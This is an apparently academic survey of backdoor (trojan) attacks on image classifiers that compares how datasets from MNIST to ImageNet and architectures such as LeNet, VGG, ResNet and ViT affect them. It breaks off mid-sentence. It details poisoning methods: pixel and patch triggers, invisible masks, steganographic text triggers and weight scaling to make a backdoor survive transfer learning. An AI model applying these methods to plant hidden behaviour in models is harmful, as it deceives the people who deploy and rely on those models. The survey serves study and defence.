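# Backdoor attacks on image classifiers from MNIST to ImageNet: effects of dataset and architecture

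## What is compared: backdoors, datasets and networks

A backdoor, or trojan, is hidden behaviour in a trained model that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. In an image classifier, the trigger might be a small white square in the corner of a photograph. The classifier labels ordinary photographs correctly, but it assigns any photograph with the square to a class the attacker picked in advance, called the target class. The model's accuracy on held-out test images, the usual check, is normal because none of those images contains the square.

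Research on backdoor attacks dates from 2017, and most of it has used very small images. In *SoK* (short for "systematization of knowledge"), Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) surveyed 183 papers on defences and found that over 73% of the defences had been tested on the small datasets MNIST or CIFAR-10, compared with about 20% on the large dataset ImageNet-1K. Testing whether findings from small images hold for large ones, and for other network architectures, is harder than it looks because changing the dataset usually changes half a dozen other things too.

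### How poisoning plants a backdoor

Attackers usually poison the training images, though they can also tamper with the training code or edit a model's weights directly. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, gave the simplest example. They copied pictures of handwritten digits and brightened one pixel in the bottom right corner of each copy, after checking that this pixel was dark in every clean picture. They labelled the altered copies with the digit they wanted the network to output, then trained the network on the clean and altered pictures together.

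A classifier with a single layer is enough to show why this works. Let $x_j$ be the brightness of pixel $j$, and let the score of class $k$ be

$$s_k = \sum_j w_{kj}\,x_j + b_k,$$

with the highest score deciding the class. Standard training changes each weight $w_{kj}$ in proportion to $(y_k - p_k)\,x_j$, where $p_k$ is the probability that the model currently gives to class $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others. The corner pixel has $x_j = 0$ in every clean image. Clean images therefore never change the weights on that pixel, and those weights never change the score of a clean image. Only the poisoned images act on them. Each one pushes the target class's weight up and every other class's weight down.

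Suppose the target is "1", and a clean picture of a 7 scores 9 for "7" and 2 for "1". The bright corner pixel adds 4 to the score for "1" and takes 4 from the score for "7", so the triggered picture scores 6 for "1" and 5 for "7", and the classifier outputs "1". Without the bright pixel, the picture still scores 9 for "7". The poisoned sevens also push the weights on the other pixels in the wrong direction, because they show the shape of a 7 under the label "1", but the clean sevens outweigh them as long as the poisoned ones are few.

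Datasets of photographs rarely have a pixel that is dark in every image, so a network has to learn to distinguish the trigger from ordinary scenery. How easily it does so could depend on both the images and the network's architecture.

This is a dirty-label attack, in which the attacker alters the images and relabels them as the target class. In a clean-label attack, the altered images keep their correct labels, so a person checking the labels finds nothing wrong. However, the attacker can normally use only images that already belong to the target class. Most backdoors have one target class. A many-target backdoor has triggers that can make the network classify an image as any of several classes, or as any class in the dataset.

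### The four measures

Let $n$ be the number of training images and $m$ the number of poisoned ones. Then $m$ is the poison count, and the poisoning rate is

$$\varepsilon = \frac{m}{n}.$$

Papers differ slightly in the denominator they use for the poisoning rate. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in another paper titled *SoK*, replaced clean images with poisoned versions, so the training set stayed the same size. Gu and colleagues added poisoned copies to the original images. If the added copies equal 10% of the original set, they make up 0.1/1.1, or about 9.1%, of the enlarged set. At a rate of 0.5%, the difference is negligible.

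Clean accuracy is the share of $N$ ordinary test images that the model $F$ classifies correctly:

$$\text{clean accuracy} = \frac{\#\{i : F(x_i) = y_i\}}{N}.$$

For the attack success rate (ASR), the experimenter puts the trigger on test images, normally those whose true class is not the target class $t$, and counts how many the model assigns to $t$. With $\hat{x}_i$ for the triggered version of image $x_i$,

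$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\#\{i : y_i \neq t,\ F(\hat{x}_i) = t\}}{\#\{i : y_i \neq t\}}.$$

Excluding the target class from the test set matters more when a dataset has few classes. If the test set includes it, a clean model with perfect accuracy scores an ASR of about 10% on a dataset with ten equal classes and 0.1% on one with a thousand, because it classifies the target-class images correctly. An ASR near 10% on MNIST or CIFAR-10 can therefore mean that the attack failed.

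ASR is also uninformative when clean accuracy falls to near chance. Some defences damage a network so badly that it assigns nearly every image to one class. Its ASR is then close to zero for every other target class, so a low ASR is no evidence that the defence worked.

### Five datasets

MNIST is the smallest and most uniform of the datasets. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, describe digits scaled to fit a 20×20 pixel box and centred in a 28×28 greyscale image. As a result, the corners are almost empty, while a trigger in the middle overlaps the digit. The task is close to solved. *The MNIST Database* lists test error rates of 12% for a plain linear classifier, 0.95% for the convolutional network LeNet-5, and 0.23% for a committee of 35 networks from 2012.

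CIFAR-10 contains 32×32-pixel colour photographs in ten classes, including airplane, frog and truck. CIFAR-100 has the same number of images at the same size, but Krizhevsky's *The CIFAR-10 dataset* lists 100 classes for it, some closely related, such as maple, oak and willow. Each CIFAR-100 class has a tenth as many training images as a CIFAR-10 class.

Tiny ImageNet has 200 classes with 500 training images each, at 64×64 pixels, according to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for tiny-imagenet*. Galilai-group's *Tiny ImageNet* notes that it is a downsized subset of the ImageNet competition data. This overlap matters when an experiment starts from a network already trained on ImageNet.

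ImageNet-1K is the version of ImageNet made for a recognition competition in 2012, according to *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favourite Dataset* (2024). The full ImageNet is more than ten times larger. ImageNet's makers collected candidate pictures through image search engines and paid online workers to vote on whether each one showed the intended object (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, 2014). The thousand classes in ImageNet-1K include 120 breeds of dog. The object fills 35.8% of the picture in an average class. *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks for Computer-Aided Detection* (2016) notes that objects can be partly hidden, cut off or small, unlike those in earlier public datasets. The photographs vary in size, but most networks take them at 224×224 pixels.

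| Dataset | Training images | Classes | Training images per class | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 10 | about 6,000 | 28×28, grey |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 10 | 5,000 | 32×32, colour |
| CIFAR-100 | 50,000 | 100 | 500 | 32×32, colour |
| Tiny ImageNet | 100,000 | 200 | 500 | 64×64, colour |
| ImageNet-1K | 1,281,167 | 1,000 | 732 to 1,300 | varies; usually 224×224 at input |

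Several properties of the datasets change at once from the top of this table to the bottom, and papers often sum them up as a rise in "dataset complexity". From CIFAR-10 to ImageNet-1K, the number of training images grows about 26-fold, the number of classes 100-fold and the number of input pixels 49-fold, while the number of images per class falls to roughly a quarter. A study cannot vary all of these separately, because the number of images is the number of classes times the images per class. CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 comes closest to a controlled comparison, because resolution, total size and source stay fixed and only the division into classes changes.

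How well a model can learn the task changes as well. Abad and colleagues (2023) trained four networks without any poison on three of the datasets and measured these clean accuracies:

| Network | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 98.5% | 85.2% | 21.7% |
| GoogLeNet | 98.8% | 92.5% | 70.1% |
| VGG-19 | 99.1% | 93.0% | 72.7% |
| ResNet-152 | 98.8% | 96.9% | 84.0% |

On MNIST the four are within a point of each other. On Tiny ImageNet they spread over 62 points, so a comparison of backdoors in AlexNet and ResNet on that dataset is also a comparison of a poor classifier with a good one. (Part of AlexNet's deficit comes from the way the experimenters trained it, of which more below.)

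### The same rate and the same patch on different datasets

The number of poisoned images at a given poisoning rate depends on the size of the training set. A rate of 0.5% is 300 images on MNIST, 250 on CIFAR-10 and about 6,400 on ImageNet-1K. An attacker who can insert 300 images therefore reaches 0.5% on MNIST but only 0.023% on ImageNet-1K.

| Dataset | Poison count at 0.5% | Rate from 300 images | One whole class as a share of the data | Area of a 3×3 patch |
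|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 300 | 0.5% | about 10% | 1.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 0.6% | 10% | 0.88% |
| CIFAR-100 | 250 | 0.6% | 1% | 0.88% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 500 | 0.3% | 0.5% | 0.22% |
| ImageNet-1K | about 6,400 | 0.023% | at most 0.1% | 0.018% at 224×224 |

It is not obvious whether an experimenter should hold the poisoning rate or the number of poisoned images fixed. Networks train on small random batches, so the rate determines the poison's average share of each training step. At a rate of 0.5%, a batch of 128 contains 0.64 poisoned images on average, whatever the dataset. The number of poisoned images determines how many different pictures the trigger appears on, and therefore how much evidence there is that the trigger alone, rather than a particular background, goes with the target label. Two experiments that match on one measure will differ on the other unless their training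 sets are the same size.

Clean-label attacks that poison only images of the target class cannot have a poisoning rate above that class's share of the data, which generally shrinks as the number of classes grows. Abad and colleagues (2025) reached a rate of only 1% by poisoning an entire class of CIFAR-100, and on ImageNet-1K they could not match the rates of their dirty-label attacks. Dirty-label attacks do not have this limit, but adding 6,400 relabelled images to an ImageNet class with at most 1,300 genuine ones would leave most of that class poisoned, which matters for defences that search the training data.

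Patch triggers, small fixed blocks of pixels pasted onto the image, also cover a smaller share of a larger image. A 3×3 patch covers 9 of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR image, or about 0.9%. On a 224×224 image it covers 9 of 50,176, which is under 0.02%. The patch would have to be 21×21 to cover the same share as on CIFAR. Abad and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem by setting the patch's width at 4%, 6% or 8% of the image's width, so that it covered 0.16%, 0.36% or 0.64% of the area on every dataset.

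### Seven kinds of network

All but one of the networks below are convolutional. A convolutional layer slides small filters across the image, and each filter responds wherever its pattern occurs. Pooling layers shrink the resulting maps, and fully connected layers turn them into class scores. Each neuron in a fully connected layer takes input from every neuron in the previous layer. The numbers that an inner layer computes for an image are called the image's latent features.

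**LeNet** is a family of networks that a group at AT&T Bell Laboratories developed between 1988 and 1998 to read handwritten characters. The LeNet-style network that Gu and colleagues used for MNIST has two convolutional layers with 5×5-pixel filters, followed by two fully connected layers. It has about 280,000 weights, some 95% of them in the fully connected layers. A trigger's signal passes through only these four layers to reach the output.

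**AlexNet**, from 2012, has five convolutional and three fully connected layers and about 60 million parameters. It uses dropout, which switches off randomly chosen neurons at each training step so that the network doesn't depend too heavily on any one of them. Dropout might disrupt a backdoor that depends on a few neurons more than it disrupts ordinary recognition, which uses many.

**VGG**, from 2014, stacks many layers of 3×3 filters. VGG-19 has 16 convolutional layers and, like AlexNet, ends in three large fully connected layers. Abad and colleagues (2023) note that AlexNet applies dropout before the fully connected layers, to the output of the last convolution, whereas VGG applies it after them. They suspect that this difference affects backdoors but are not certain.

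**GoogLeNet** won the ImageNet competition in 2014. Its building blocks apply filters of several sizes in parallel and join the results, which might help it detect triggers of different sizes. Before its single fully connected layer, the network averages each feature map over the whole image, which could dilute a strong response in one corner.

**ResNet**, from 2015, adds skip connections, so a block of layers computes $x + f(x)$ instead of $f(x)$ and its input also passes on unchanged. This made very deep networks trainable. The versions used in backdoor experiments range from 18 to 152 layers. A skip connection might carry an early layer's response to a trigger deep into the network largely unchanged. The response could also bypass a layer that a defence has pruned or retrained.

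**DenseNet** extends this idea by giving each layer in a block the outputs of all earlier layers, side by side rather than summed. Later layers can therefore directly use simple early features, such as the edge of a white square, and a defender who wants to remove these features may have to search several parts of the network.

The **vision transformer** (ViT) cuts the image into squares and turns each into a list of numbers. Instead of a stack of convolutions, it updates these lists through attention, a weighted exchange of information between any of the squares, starting in the first layer. The common version, ViT-B/16, uses squares of 16×16 pixels, so a 224×224 image has 196 of them. A 3×3 trigger can fit inside a single square, and attention could then spread its influence across the whole image at once. A CIFAR image at its original 32×32 size would yield only four squares, so experimenters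 normally enlarge it first.

None of these reasons to expect a difference between architectures is evidence that one exists. ResNet-152 has skip connections, many more layers than VGG-19 and only one fully connected layer, so a gap in ASR between the two cannot show which feature caused it. Removing only the skip connections from a ResNet would better test their effect.

### Where the comparisons get confounded

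The most basic problem is that early work paired each dataset with its own network. Gu and colleagues used a small convolutional network for digits and a far larger detection network, Faster R-CNN, for 8,612 images of American traffic signs, so a difference between the two sets of results could come from the images, the network or the trigger. In later work, Abad and colleagues (2023) trained each of their four networks on all three of their datasets, and Abad and colleagues (2025) did the same with ResNet-18, VGG-19, ViT-B/16 and DenseNet-121 on MNIST, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-1K.

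Training from scratch and transfer learning are also quite different tests. Transfer learning adapts a network that already works on other data, often by retraining only the last layers and freezing the rest. A network trained from scratch on poisoned data can develop filters for the trigger in any layer, while frozen layers can detect the trigger only through features they already have. In 2023 experiments, Abad and colleagues froze everything in VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet except the last fully connected layer and the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the signals between layers. AlexNet hardly learned the backdoor this way, so they trained more of its layers. This lowered its accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, which had been about 46% with those layers frozen. AlexNet's results therefore reflect a different training method as well as a different architecture.

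Pretraining can also favour one dataset over another. A network pretrained on ImageNet has already learned the classes of Tiny ImageNet, probably from larger copies of many of the same photographs, but it has had no such preparation for handwritten digits. The stage at which the backdoor is introduced matters too. Abad and colleagues (2023) poison the data for the new task, whereas in the transfer attack of Gu and colleagues the victim downloads a model that already has a backdoor and retrains it on clean images. An attack that succeeds in one setting may not succeed in the other.

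Resizing makes it harder to compare results across resolutions. The 2023 experiments enlarged MNIST images to 64×64 pixels, CIFAR-10 images to 128×128 and Tiny ImageNet images to 224×224. Enlarging a CIFAR photograph adds no detail, so a result at 128×128 is little evidence about real photographs of that size. The effect of resizing on the trigger depends on when the trigger is added. A 3×3 patch added before a CIFAR image is enlarged to 224×224 grows with the image and still covers 0.9% of its area, while one added afterwards covers 0.018% and has sharper edges than anything else in the smoothed image. Random cropping, a routine step in ImageNet training, can remove a corner trigger entirely.

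Even careful studies change training settings between combinations of dataset and network. Abad and colleagues (2023) used batches of 128 images for MNIST and CIFAR-10 but 32 for Tiny ImageNet, because of limited hardware memory. They also replaced Adam, their usual training algorithm, with plain stochastic gradient descent for VGG on Tiny ImageNet, which raised accuracy from about 37% to about 72%. Both choices were sensible, but they mean that the VGG results for Tiny ImageNet and CIFAR-10 differ in dataset, image size, batch size and training algorithm at once.

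## Early attacks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

The backdoor experiments of 2017 to 2019 showed that poisoning works and gave some idea of where a network stores a backdoor. They are weaker evidence on whether the dataset or the architecture determines how easily a network learns one, because they mostly used small networks on MNIST and larger ones on other datasets.

### BadNets on handwritten digits

In 2017, Gu and colleagues poisoned a LeNet-style digit classifier that had 16 filters in its first convolutional layer and 32 in its second. After two rounds of pooling, the fully connected layers receive 32 maps of 4×4 cells, or 512 numbers. The network reached 99.5% accuracy when trained on clean data. Gu and colleagues left the architecture unchanged because they were modelling a customer who specifies the network and outsources only the training.

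BadNets tested two triggers on MNIST, a single bright pixel and a small pattern of bright pixels, both in the same corner of the image. It also tested two ways of labelling the triggered images. In the single-target attack, triggered images of one digit get the label of one other digit, and the paper tested all 90 ordered pairs. In the all-to-all attack, every triggered digit gets the label of the next digit up, so a 3 is labelled as a 4.

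With the single-pixel trigger, the ASR was at least 99.91% for all 90 pairs of source and target digits, and was lowest for 1 to 5. Clean error never rose by more than 0.17 percentage points. In the all-to-all attack, the average ASR was 99.44%, and clean error was 0.48%, compared with 0.50% for a network trained without poisoned data.

The all-to-all attack is the harder of the two because the trigger alone doesn't determine the output label. The network has to recognise the digit and then shift the label by one, so it should fail on triggered images about as often as on clean ones. The error rates roughly fit this. The digit 9 was the hardest for the poisoned network, and its error rate was 0.99% both with and without the trigger.

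Gu and colleagues then visualized the first-layer filters and found some that seemed dedicated to detecting the trigger. They did not report removing these filters to see whether the backdoor disappeared, so this evidence is only suggestive.

A bright pixel in the last four rows and columns of the image can affect only the bottom right cell of each final 4×4 map, or 32 of the 512 numbers that reach the fully connected layers. But that cell also responds to a 16×16 block of the image, which usually includes part of the digit. The network therefore needs some way to tell an isolated bright pixel from the end of a pen stroke, and a dedicated filter would do this in the first layer.

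The attack poisoned a large share of the training data by later standards. Gu and colleagues reported that it still worked when triggered images made up "only 10%" of the training set, or roughly 6,000 images. In some cases they had to adjust the batch size and step size to get the network to learn the poisoned labels.

Liu, Xie and Srivastava (2017), in *Neural Trojans*, used far fewer poisoned images and an even simpler network, with one hidden layer of 300 neurons and no convolutions. Their trigger was an entire image of the digit 4 in a computer font, which resembles a handwritten 4 but does not belong to MNIST. They added 864 of these to the 60,000 training images, about 1.4% of the total, and trained ten networks, one for each possible target digit. On average, the networks gave 99.2% of unseen printed fours the attacker's label, though one of the ten targets was "4" itself, which a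 clean network might well have predicted anyway. Clean accuracy fell from 97.97% to 97.77%. A backdoor on MNIST evidently does not require convolutional filters.

### Traffic signs and transfer learning

Gu and colleagues' second experiment used photographs of American roads. Their detection network, Faster R-CNN, located each sign and classified it as a stop, speed-limit or warning sign. The trigger was a yellow square, a picture of a bomb or a picture of a flower. They scaled it to the sign in each photograph so that it looked about the size of a Post-it note. They labelled stop signs with a trigger as speed-limit signs.

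The three networks misclassified 90.3%, 94.2% and 93.7% of triggered stop signs in this way. Average clean accuracy was between 87.1% and 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for the clean network. But with the bomb trigger, accuracy on ordinary speed-limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, which a customer could have noticed by checking each class separately. Gu and colleagues also stuck a yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified it as a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

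This time they found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer that were active only when the trigger was present, but no first-layer filters dedicated to it. Gu and colleagues suggested that the network builds up its trigger detector over several layers because signs appear at many sizes and angles. That is plausible, but Faster R-CNN is also much larger than the digit classifier and might have spread the detector over several layers on simpler images too.

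These neurons mattered in the transfer-learning experiment, where the victim adapts the backdoored American network to Swedish signs. The victim keeps the convolutional layers and retrains all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean images, with five classes instead of three. Gu and colleagues tried strengthening the backdoor before the victim downloaded the network by multiplying the weights feeding the trigger neurons by a factor $k$.

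| American network used as the starting point | Accuracy on clean Swedish signs | Accuracy on signs with the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| Backdoor, $k=1$ | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoor, $k=20$ | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoor, $k=100$ | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The ordinary backdoor lowered accuracy by 13.3 points when the trigger was present. The 25% drop reported in the paper's abstract comes from the version with $k=20$, which also lowered clean accuracy to 4.4 points below that of the honest network. This version requires editing the weights, so an attacker who can only poison data could not create it.

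The network could still detect the trigger after retraining. However, the layers that had linked the trigger to a particular wrong class had been replaced, and the new layers were trained without triggered images. The trigger therefore reduced accuracy on Swedish signs but did not cause the network to assign them to a class the attacker had chosen, so Gu and colleagues measured lost accuracy here rather than ASR.

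### An invisible mask

A yellow square is easy for a person to spot. Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, replaced the patch with a faint change across the whole image. They made two kinds of mask. The static mask divides the image into blocks of $r \times r$ pixels and brightens the same pixel in each block by a small amount $c$:

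$$v_{ij} = \begin{cases} c & \text{if } i \equiv a \text{ and } j \equiv b \pmod r, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $a$ and $b$ fix the position within the block. With 2×2 blocks, it changes a quarter of the pixels.

The adaptive mask depends on the images and on a trained model. The attacker goes through images of the source class one at a time. Whenever an image $x$ with the current mask $v$ is not yet classified as the target class $t$, the attacker looks for the smallest extra change $\Delta$ that would make it so,

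$$\min_{\Delta} \lVert \Delta \rVert_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x + v + \Delta) = t,$$

and adds it to the mask. The attacker then cuts the mask back so that no pixel changes by more than a set limit. At a limit of 10 brightness levels out of 255, this mask fooled an unpoisoned traffic-sign classifier only 1.6% of the time, so the high success rates after poisoning came from the backdoor.

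On MNIST, Liao and colleagues attacked a network based on LeNet-5, using the static mask at a strength of one brightness level, with 0 as the source digit and 2 as the target. Ten poisoned samples in a training set of 55,000 (about 0.02%) gave an ASR of nearly 100% with no loss of accuracy. When they poisoned a network that was already trained and receiving updates, one poisoned sample per batch was enough for an ASR of 100%.

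For CIFAR-10, Liao and colleagues updated a pretrained network modelled on VGG-16, with 13 convolutional layers, on batches of 128 images with ten poisoned samples in each. The masks had a strength of 10, and the attack aimed to make the network classify airplanes as birds. After about 500 batches, or about 5,000 poisoned samples (not necessarily all different), both masks had an attack success rate above 98%, and accuracy on clean images had fallen by 0.5%.

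During these updates, the network first learned the backdoor, and after a few more rounds its clean accuracy dropped by about 8%. Clean accuracy then recovered to around 93%, while the ASR temporarily fell to 10% even though the poisoning continued. With more poisoned batches, the ASR climbed above 98% and clean accuracy held. Liao and colleagues did not say which of the two masks gave these results. They suspected that a network this deep is sensitive to small changes in its weights early in the update, but they did not try a shallower one on CIFAR-10.

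Liao and colleagues did not look for the smallest amount of poison that would work on CIFAR-10, and the set-ups differ in many other ways, so these results do not show that CIFAR-10 needs 500 times as much poison as MNIST.

Liao and colleagues' main experiments, on German traffic signs, make a somewhat better comparison. The images are 32×32 pixels in 43 classes. They again trained a small network from scratch, with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. With 4,000 poisoned images and the static mask at strength 10, average ASR over five pairs of classes was 72% when the attacker used the victim's own training images and 22% when the attacker used separate ones. On MNIST, ten samples and a mask a tenth as strong had been enough. Neither network is deep, so depth cannot explain the difference. The images or the task probably account for part of it, although the MNIST result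 comes from a single pair of digits.

### Text hidden in the lowest bits

Simple images do not always make backdoors easier, since another invisible trigger worked no better on MNIST than on CIFAR-10. In *Invisible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks via Steganography and Regularization*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2019) hid the word "Apple", repeated 100 times, in each poisoned image. Computers store each brightness value as eight binary digits, and changing the last one alters the brightness by at most one level. Li and colleagues overwrote these last digits with the binary code of the text, moving on to the second-last digits when they ran out of space. They then retrained a working classifier on the clean and poisoned images together.

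Li and colleagues tested all 90 pairs of source and target class on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, with ResNet-18, every pair had a high attack success rate (ASR). On MNIST, with a network of two convolutional and two fully connected layers, many pairs had a high ASR but some did not, and the worst, 2 to 6, reached only 68.22%. Clean accuracy on MNIST fell from 99.5% to as low as 96.19%. The researchers thought that some pairs of digits lie further apart in the pretrained model, which makes it harder to create a shortcut from one to the other, and that a longer text would help.

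The text may not have been an equally strong trigger on the two datasets. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 brightness values, so the 4,000-bit text fills the last bit of each value and part of the second-last. An MNIST image has only 784 values, so the same method would reach the sixth-last bit, a far more visible change. Li and colleagues reported near-perfect similarity scores for MNIST, so they may have embedded less of the text there.

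They also compared three triggers on MNIST alone, using the same network architecture and trying to make it classify 4s as 7s. They calculated their poisoning rates from images of the source digit only.

| Trigger | Poisoned share of the source digit | Passes through the data | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| One bright pixel | 50% | 80 | 99.49% |
| Four bright pixels | 10% | 5 | 99.19% |
| Hidden text | 10% | 20 | 98.17% |

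Adding three pixels to the trigger cut the amount of poisoned data needed to a fifth and the amount of training to a sixteenth. The choice of trigger can therefore matter greatly even when the dataset and network stay the same, so a comparison of datasets that uses only one trigger may not hold for others.

### Why digits make good backgrounds for triggers

Liao and colleagues attributed their MNIST result to the digits' simple features and clean background. The clean background could make the static mask easier to detect. Suppose a network subtracts an unmarked neighbour from each brightened pixel and averages the differences over $n$ blocks. In an empty black region, the average is exactly 0 without the mask and $c$ with it, so the network could detect even the faintest mask without error.

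In a photograph, neighbouring pixels already differ. If these differences average zero, have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ and are independent, the average over $n$ blocks varies between clean photographs with a standard deviation of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$. The mask then stands out by

$$\frac{c\sqrt{n}}{\sigma}$$

standard deviations. A 32×32 image has 256 blocks of 2×2 pixels. With $\sigma = 10$, a mask of strength 1 stands out by 1.6 standard deviations, which many clean photographs would exceed by chance. A mask of strength 10 stands out by 16. The mask that was sufficient on MNIST could thus be nearly useless on photographs, but the stronger one used on CIFAR-10 should be easy to detect, and the attack there might have succeeded with less poison.

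The bright corner pixel in BadNets benefits in the same way, but a black background helps only if the trigger contrasts with it. Abad and colleagues (2023) found that networks could not identify a black trigger on MNIST because the images are already full of black pixels. Position also matters, since ASR on MNIST stayed around 10% when they put small triggers in the middle of the image, where the digit is.

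### Separating the dataset from the network

Like BadNets, both studies of invisible triggers changed the network along with the dataset.

| Study | Network on MNIST | Network on other images | Other differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues | Two convolutional and two fully connected layers | Faster R-CNN on American traffic signs | Trigger and type of task |
| Liao and colleagues | LeNet-5 style, trained from scratch | VGG-16 style on CIFAR-10, pretrained | Mask strength, amount of poison, training algorithm |
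| Li and colleagues | Two convolutional and two fully connected layers | ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 | Possibly the strength of the trigger |

*L-RED* (2020), a paper on detecting backdoors, also uses a different architecture for each dataset: LeNet-5 for MNIST and ResNet-34 for CIFAR-100. The attacks had a slightly higher ASR on CIFAR-100, the harder dataset (98.0%), than on MNIST (96.3%), but the batch size and learning rate differed too.

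There is early evidence that the choice of network affects whether a backdoor attack succeeds, even on the same dataset. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (2018), poisoning 5% of the images was enough to backdoor a ResNet on CIFAR-10, but in many cases too little to backdoor a VGG network. At 10%, the attacks on the VGG mostly succeeded. If one study had used the ResNet on MNIST and another the VGG on CIFAR-10, the difference between the networks would have looked like an effect of the dataset.

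The cleanest test of architecture's effect would train LeNet-5, AlexNet and VGG on the same datasets with the same triggers and settings. A search found no such study. *CatchBackdoor* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2021) comes closest, but it used LeNets only on MNIST, AlexNet only on CIFAR-10 and VGG only on ten animal classes from ImageNet. All its backdoored models had an ASR above 90%, at poisoning rates of 10% to 30%, which leaves little room for differences between them.

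Jin and colleagues mainly studied detection. Their method reconstructs possible triggers and measures how often these push images into a single class. They found lower scores on larger datasets and deeper networks, and attributed the lower scores on deeper networks to redundant neurons. For the BadNets attack, however, the scores hardly changed, at 91.0% on the smallest LeNet, 93.6% on AlexNet and 90.2% on VGG-16. The decline was clearer for an attack designed to evade detection, from 86.0% on the LeNet to 83.0% on AlexNet and 79.0% on VGG-16, though factors other than depth could also explain it.

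The 2023 and 2025 experiments that trained the same networks on every dataset did not include a LeNet. In Abad and colleagues' 2023 experiments, AlexNet was unusually resistant to small square triggers.

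## Patch triggers on AlexNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet

In 2023, Abad and colleagues ran far more experiments than any of the early studies had. They trained AlexNet, VGG-19, GoogLeNet and ResNet-152 on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet. They poisoned 0.5%, 1%, 1.5% or 2% of the training images with square patches in three sizes, three colours and five positions (the four corners and the middle), and trained each combination five times. They assumed an attacker who can alter and relabel some of the training images but does not know which network the victim will train.

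Abad and colleagues report a total of 11,120 backdoored models, including 320 with triggers subtler than patches and 1,200 with green patches on MNIST. But they also write that they did not use green on MNIST, which is greyscale, so the real total may be 9,920.

The ASR calculation included images of the target class, so an ASR of "around 10%" on MNIST or CIFAR-10, or "around 0%" on Tiny ImageNet, means the attack failed.

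### Corners and centres

On MNIST and CIFAR-10, small patches worked better in the corners than in the middle, and the choice of corner made no noticeable difference. In the middle, patches 4% or 6% as wide as the image had an ASR of around 10% on VGG, GoogLeNet and ResNet. At 8%, central patches worked about as well as corner patches.

Tiny ImageNet showed the opposite pattern. Central patches worked on all four networks, but corner patches mostly had an ASR of around 0%.

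Abad and colleagues suggested that this is because objects in Tiny ImageNet are often off-centre, unlike those in MNIST and CIFAR-10. That could explain why putting the patch in the centre doesn't weaken the attack on Tiny ImageNet, since it covers the object less often. It doesn't explain why corner patches fail, because a corner patch is just as visible wherever the object is.

A lack of poisoned images does not explain the poor results of corner patches on Tiny ImageNet either. At a poisoning rate of 2%, Tiny ImageNet has 2,000 poisoned images and 500 genuine ones in the target class. The same rate on CIFAR-10, where corner patches worked, gives 1,000 poisoned images and 5,000 genuine ones.

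The resizing may have contributed. ResNet and GoogLeNet shrink an image 32-fold in each direction and then average the resulting grid of cells. An MNIST image enlarged to 64×64 pixels becomes 2×2 cells, a CIFAR-10 image at 128×128 becomes 4×4, and a Tiny ImageNet image at 224×224 becomes 7×7. If a corner patch mainly affects one cell, that cell's share of the average falls from 1/4 on MNIST to 1/16 on CIFAR-10 and 1/49 on Tiny ImageNet. However, corner patches also failed on VGG, which doesn't average in this way.

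Cropping would affect all four networks. Researchers commonly resize photographs for ImageNet models to 256 pixels and keep the central 224, which cuts 6.25% of the width from each side. If the trigger were already in place, this would remove corner patches of 4% and 6% entirely and leave only a sliver of an 8% patch. Abad and colleagues mention resizing but not cropping, so it is a guess that they cropped the images. The guess fits one of their Tiny ImageNet results, where the only corner patches they report as partly successful were green ones of 8%, which reached an ASR of up to 40%.

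### Colour depends on the background

In the corners of MNIST images, black patches, which blend into the background, had a low attack success rate, while white patches worked well. In the middle of the image, where the patch covers part of the digit, both colours needed a width of 8%.

On CIFAR-10, colour mattered most for GoogLeNet. With the smallest patch and the lowest poisoning rate, the ASR was about 10% for a black patch in the top right corner and almost 90% for a white one in the bottom left. These patches differed in position as well as colour, but Abad and colleagues found the same advantage for small white patches when patches of both colours were in the top right.

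The green was a random choice, meant to avoid the extremes of black and white. It was the most effective colour in the middle of Tiny ImageNet images, and the patch with the highest ASR on CIFAR-10 was also green, central and 8% wide. Green may have worked better than black or white because photographs contain plenty of deep shadow and bright sky but fewer flat patches of mid-green.

*When Stronger Triggers Backfire* (2026) shows theoretically that, for simple classifiers on artificial data, the most effective trigger lies in the direction in which the data vary least. A white patch in the corner of an MNIST image comes close to this, because the corner pixels hardly vary across clean images.

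### Size and poisoning rate

Making the patch larger often turned a failed attack into a successful one. With white patches in the bottom left corner of MNIST images, AlexNet's ASR was around 10% at patch widths of 4% and 6% but as high as 80% at 8%. On CIFAR-10, with a black patch in the bottom right and 1% of the images poisoned, ResNet's ASR rose from 40% to over 90% when the patch width increased from 6% to 8%.

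ASR also generally rose with the poisoning rate when the patch was small, but the rate made little difference when the patch was large. Abad and colleagues concluded that patch size contributes more to ASR than the poisoning rate does.

This comparison depends on the ranges tested, though both cover a fourfold increase. The patch's area quadruples when its width doubles from 4% to 8%, as does the number of poisoned images when their share rises from 0.5% to 2%.

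Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, offer a possible reason for size to matter more. They studied a small mathematical model with two classes, in which an attacker adds a pattern of strength $\alpha$ to a fraction $\pi$ of one class and relabels it. If the model's features are frozen and it can only reweight them, the attack's success depends on $\pi\alpha^2$. If the model can learn a new feature for the trigger, success depends on $\pi\alpha^4$. The strength needed for a given ASR is therefore

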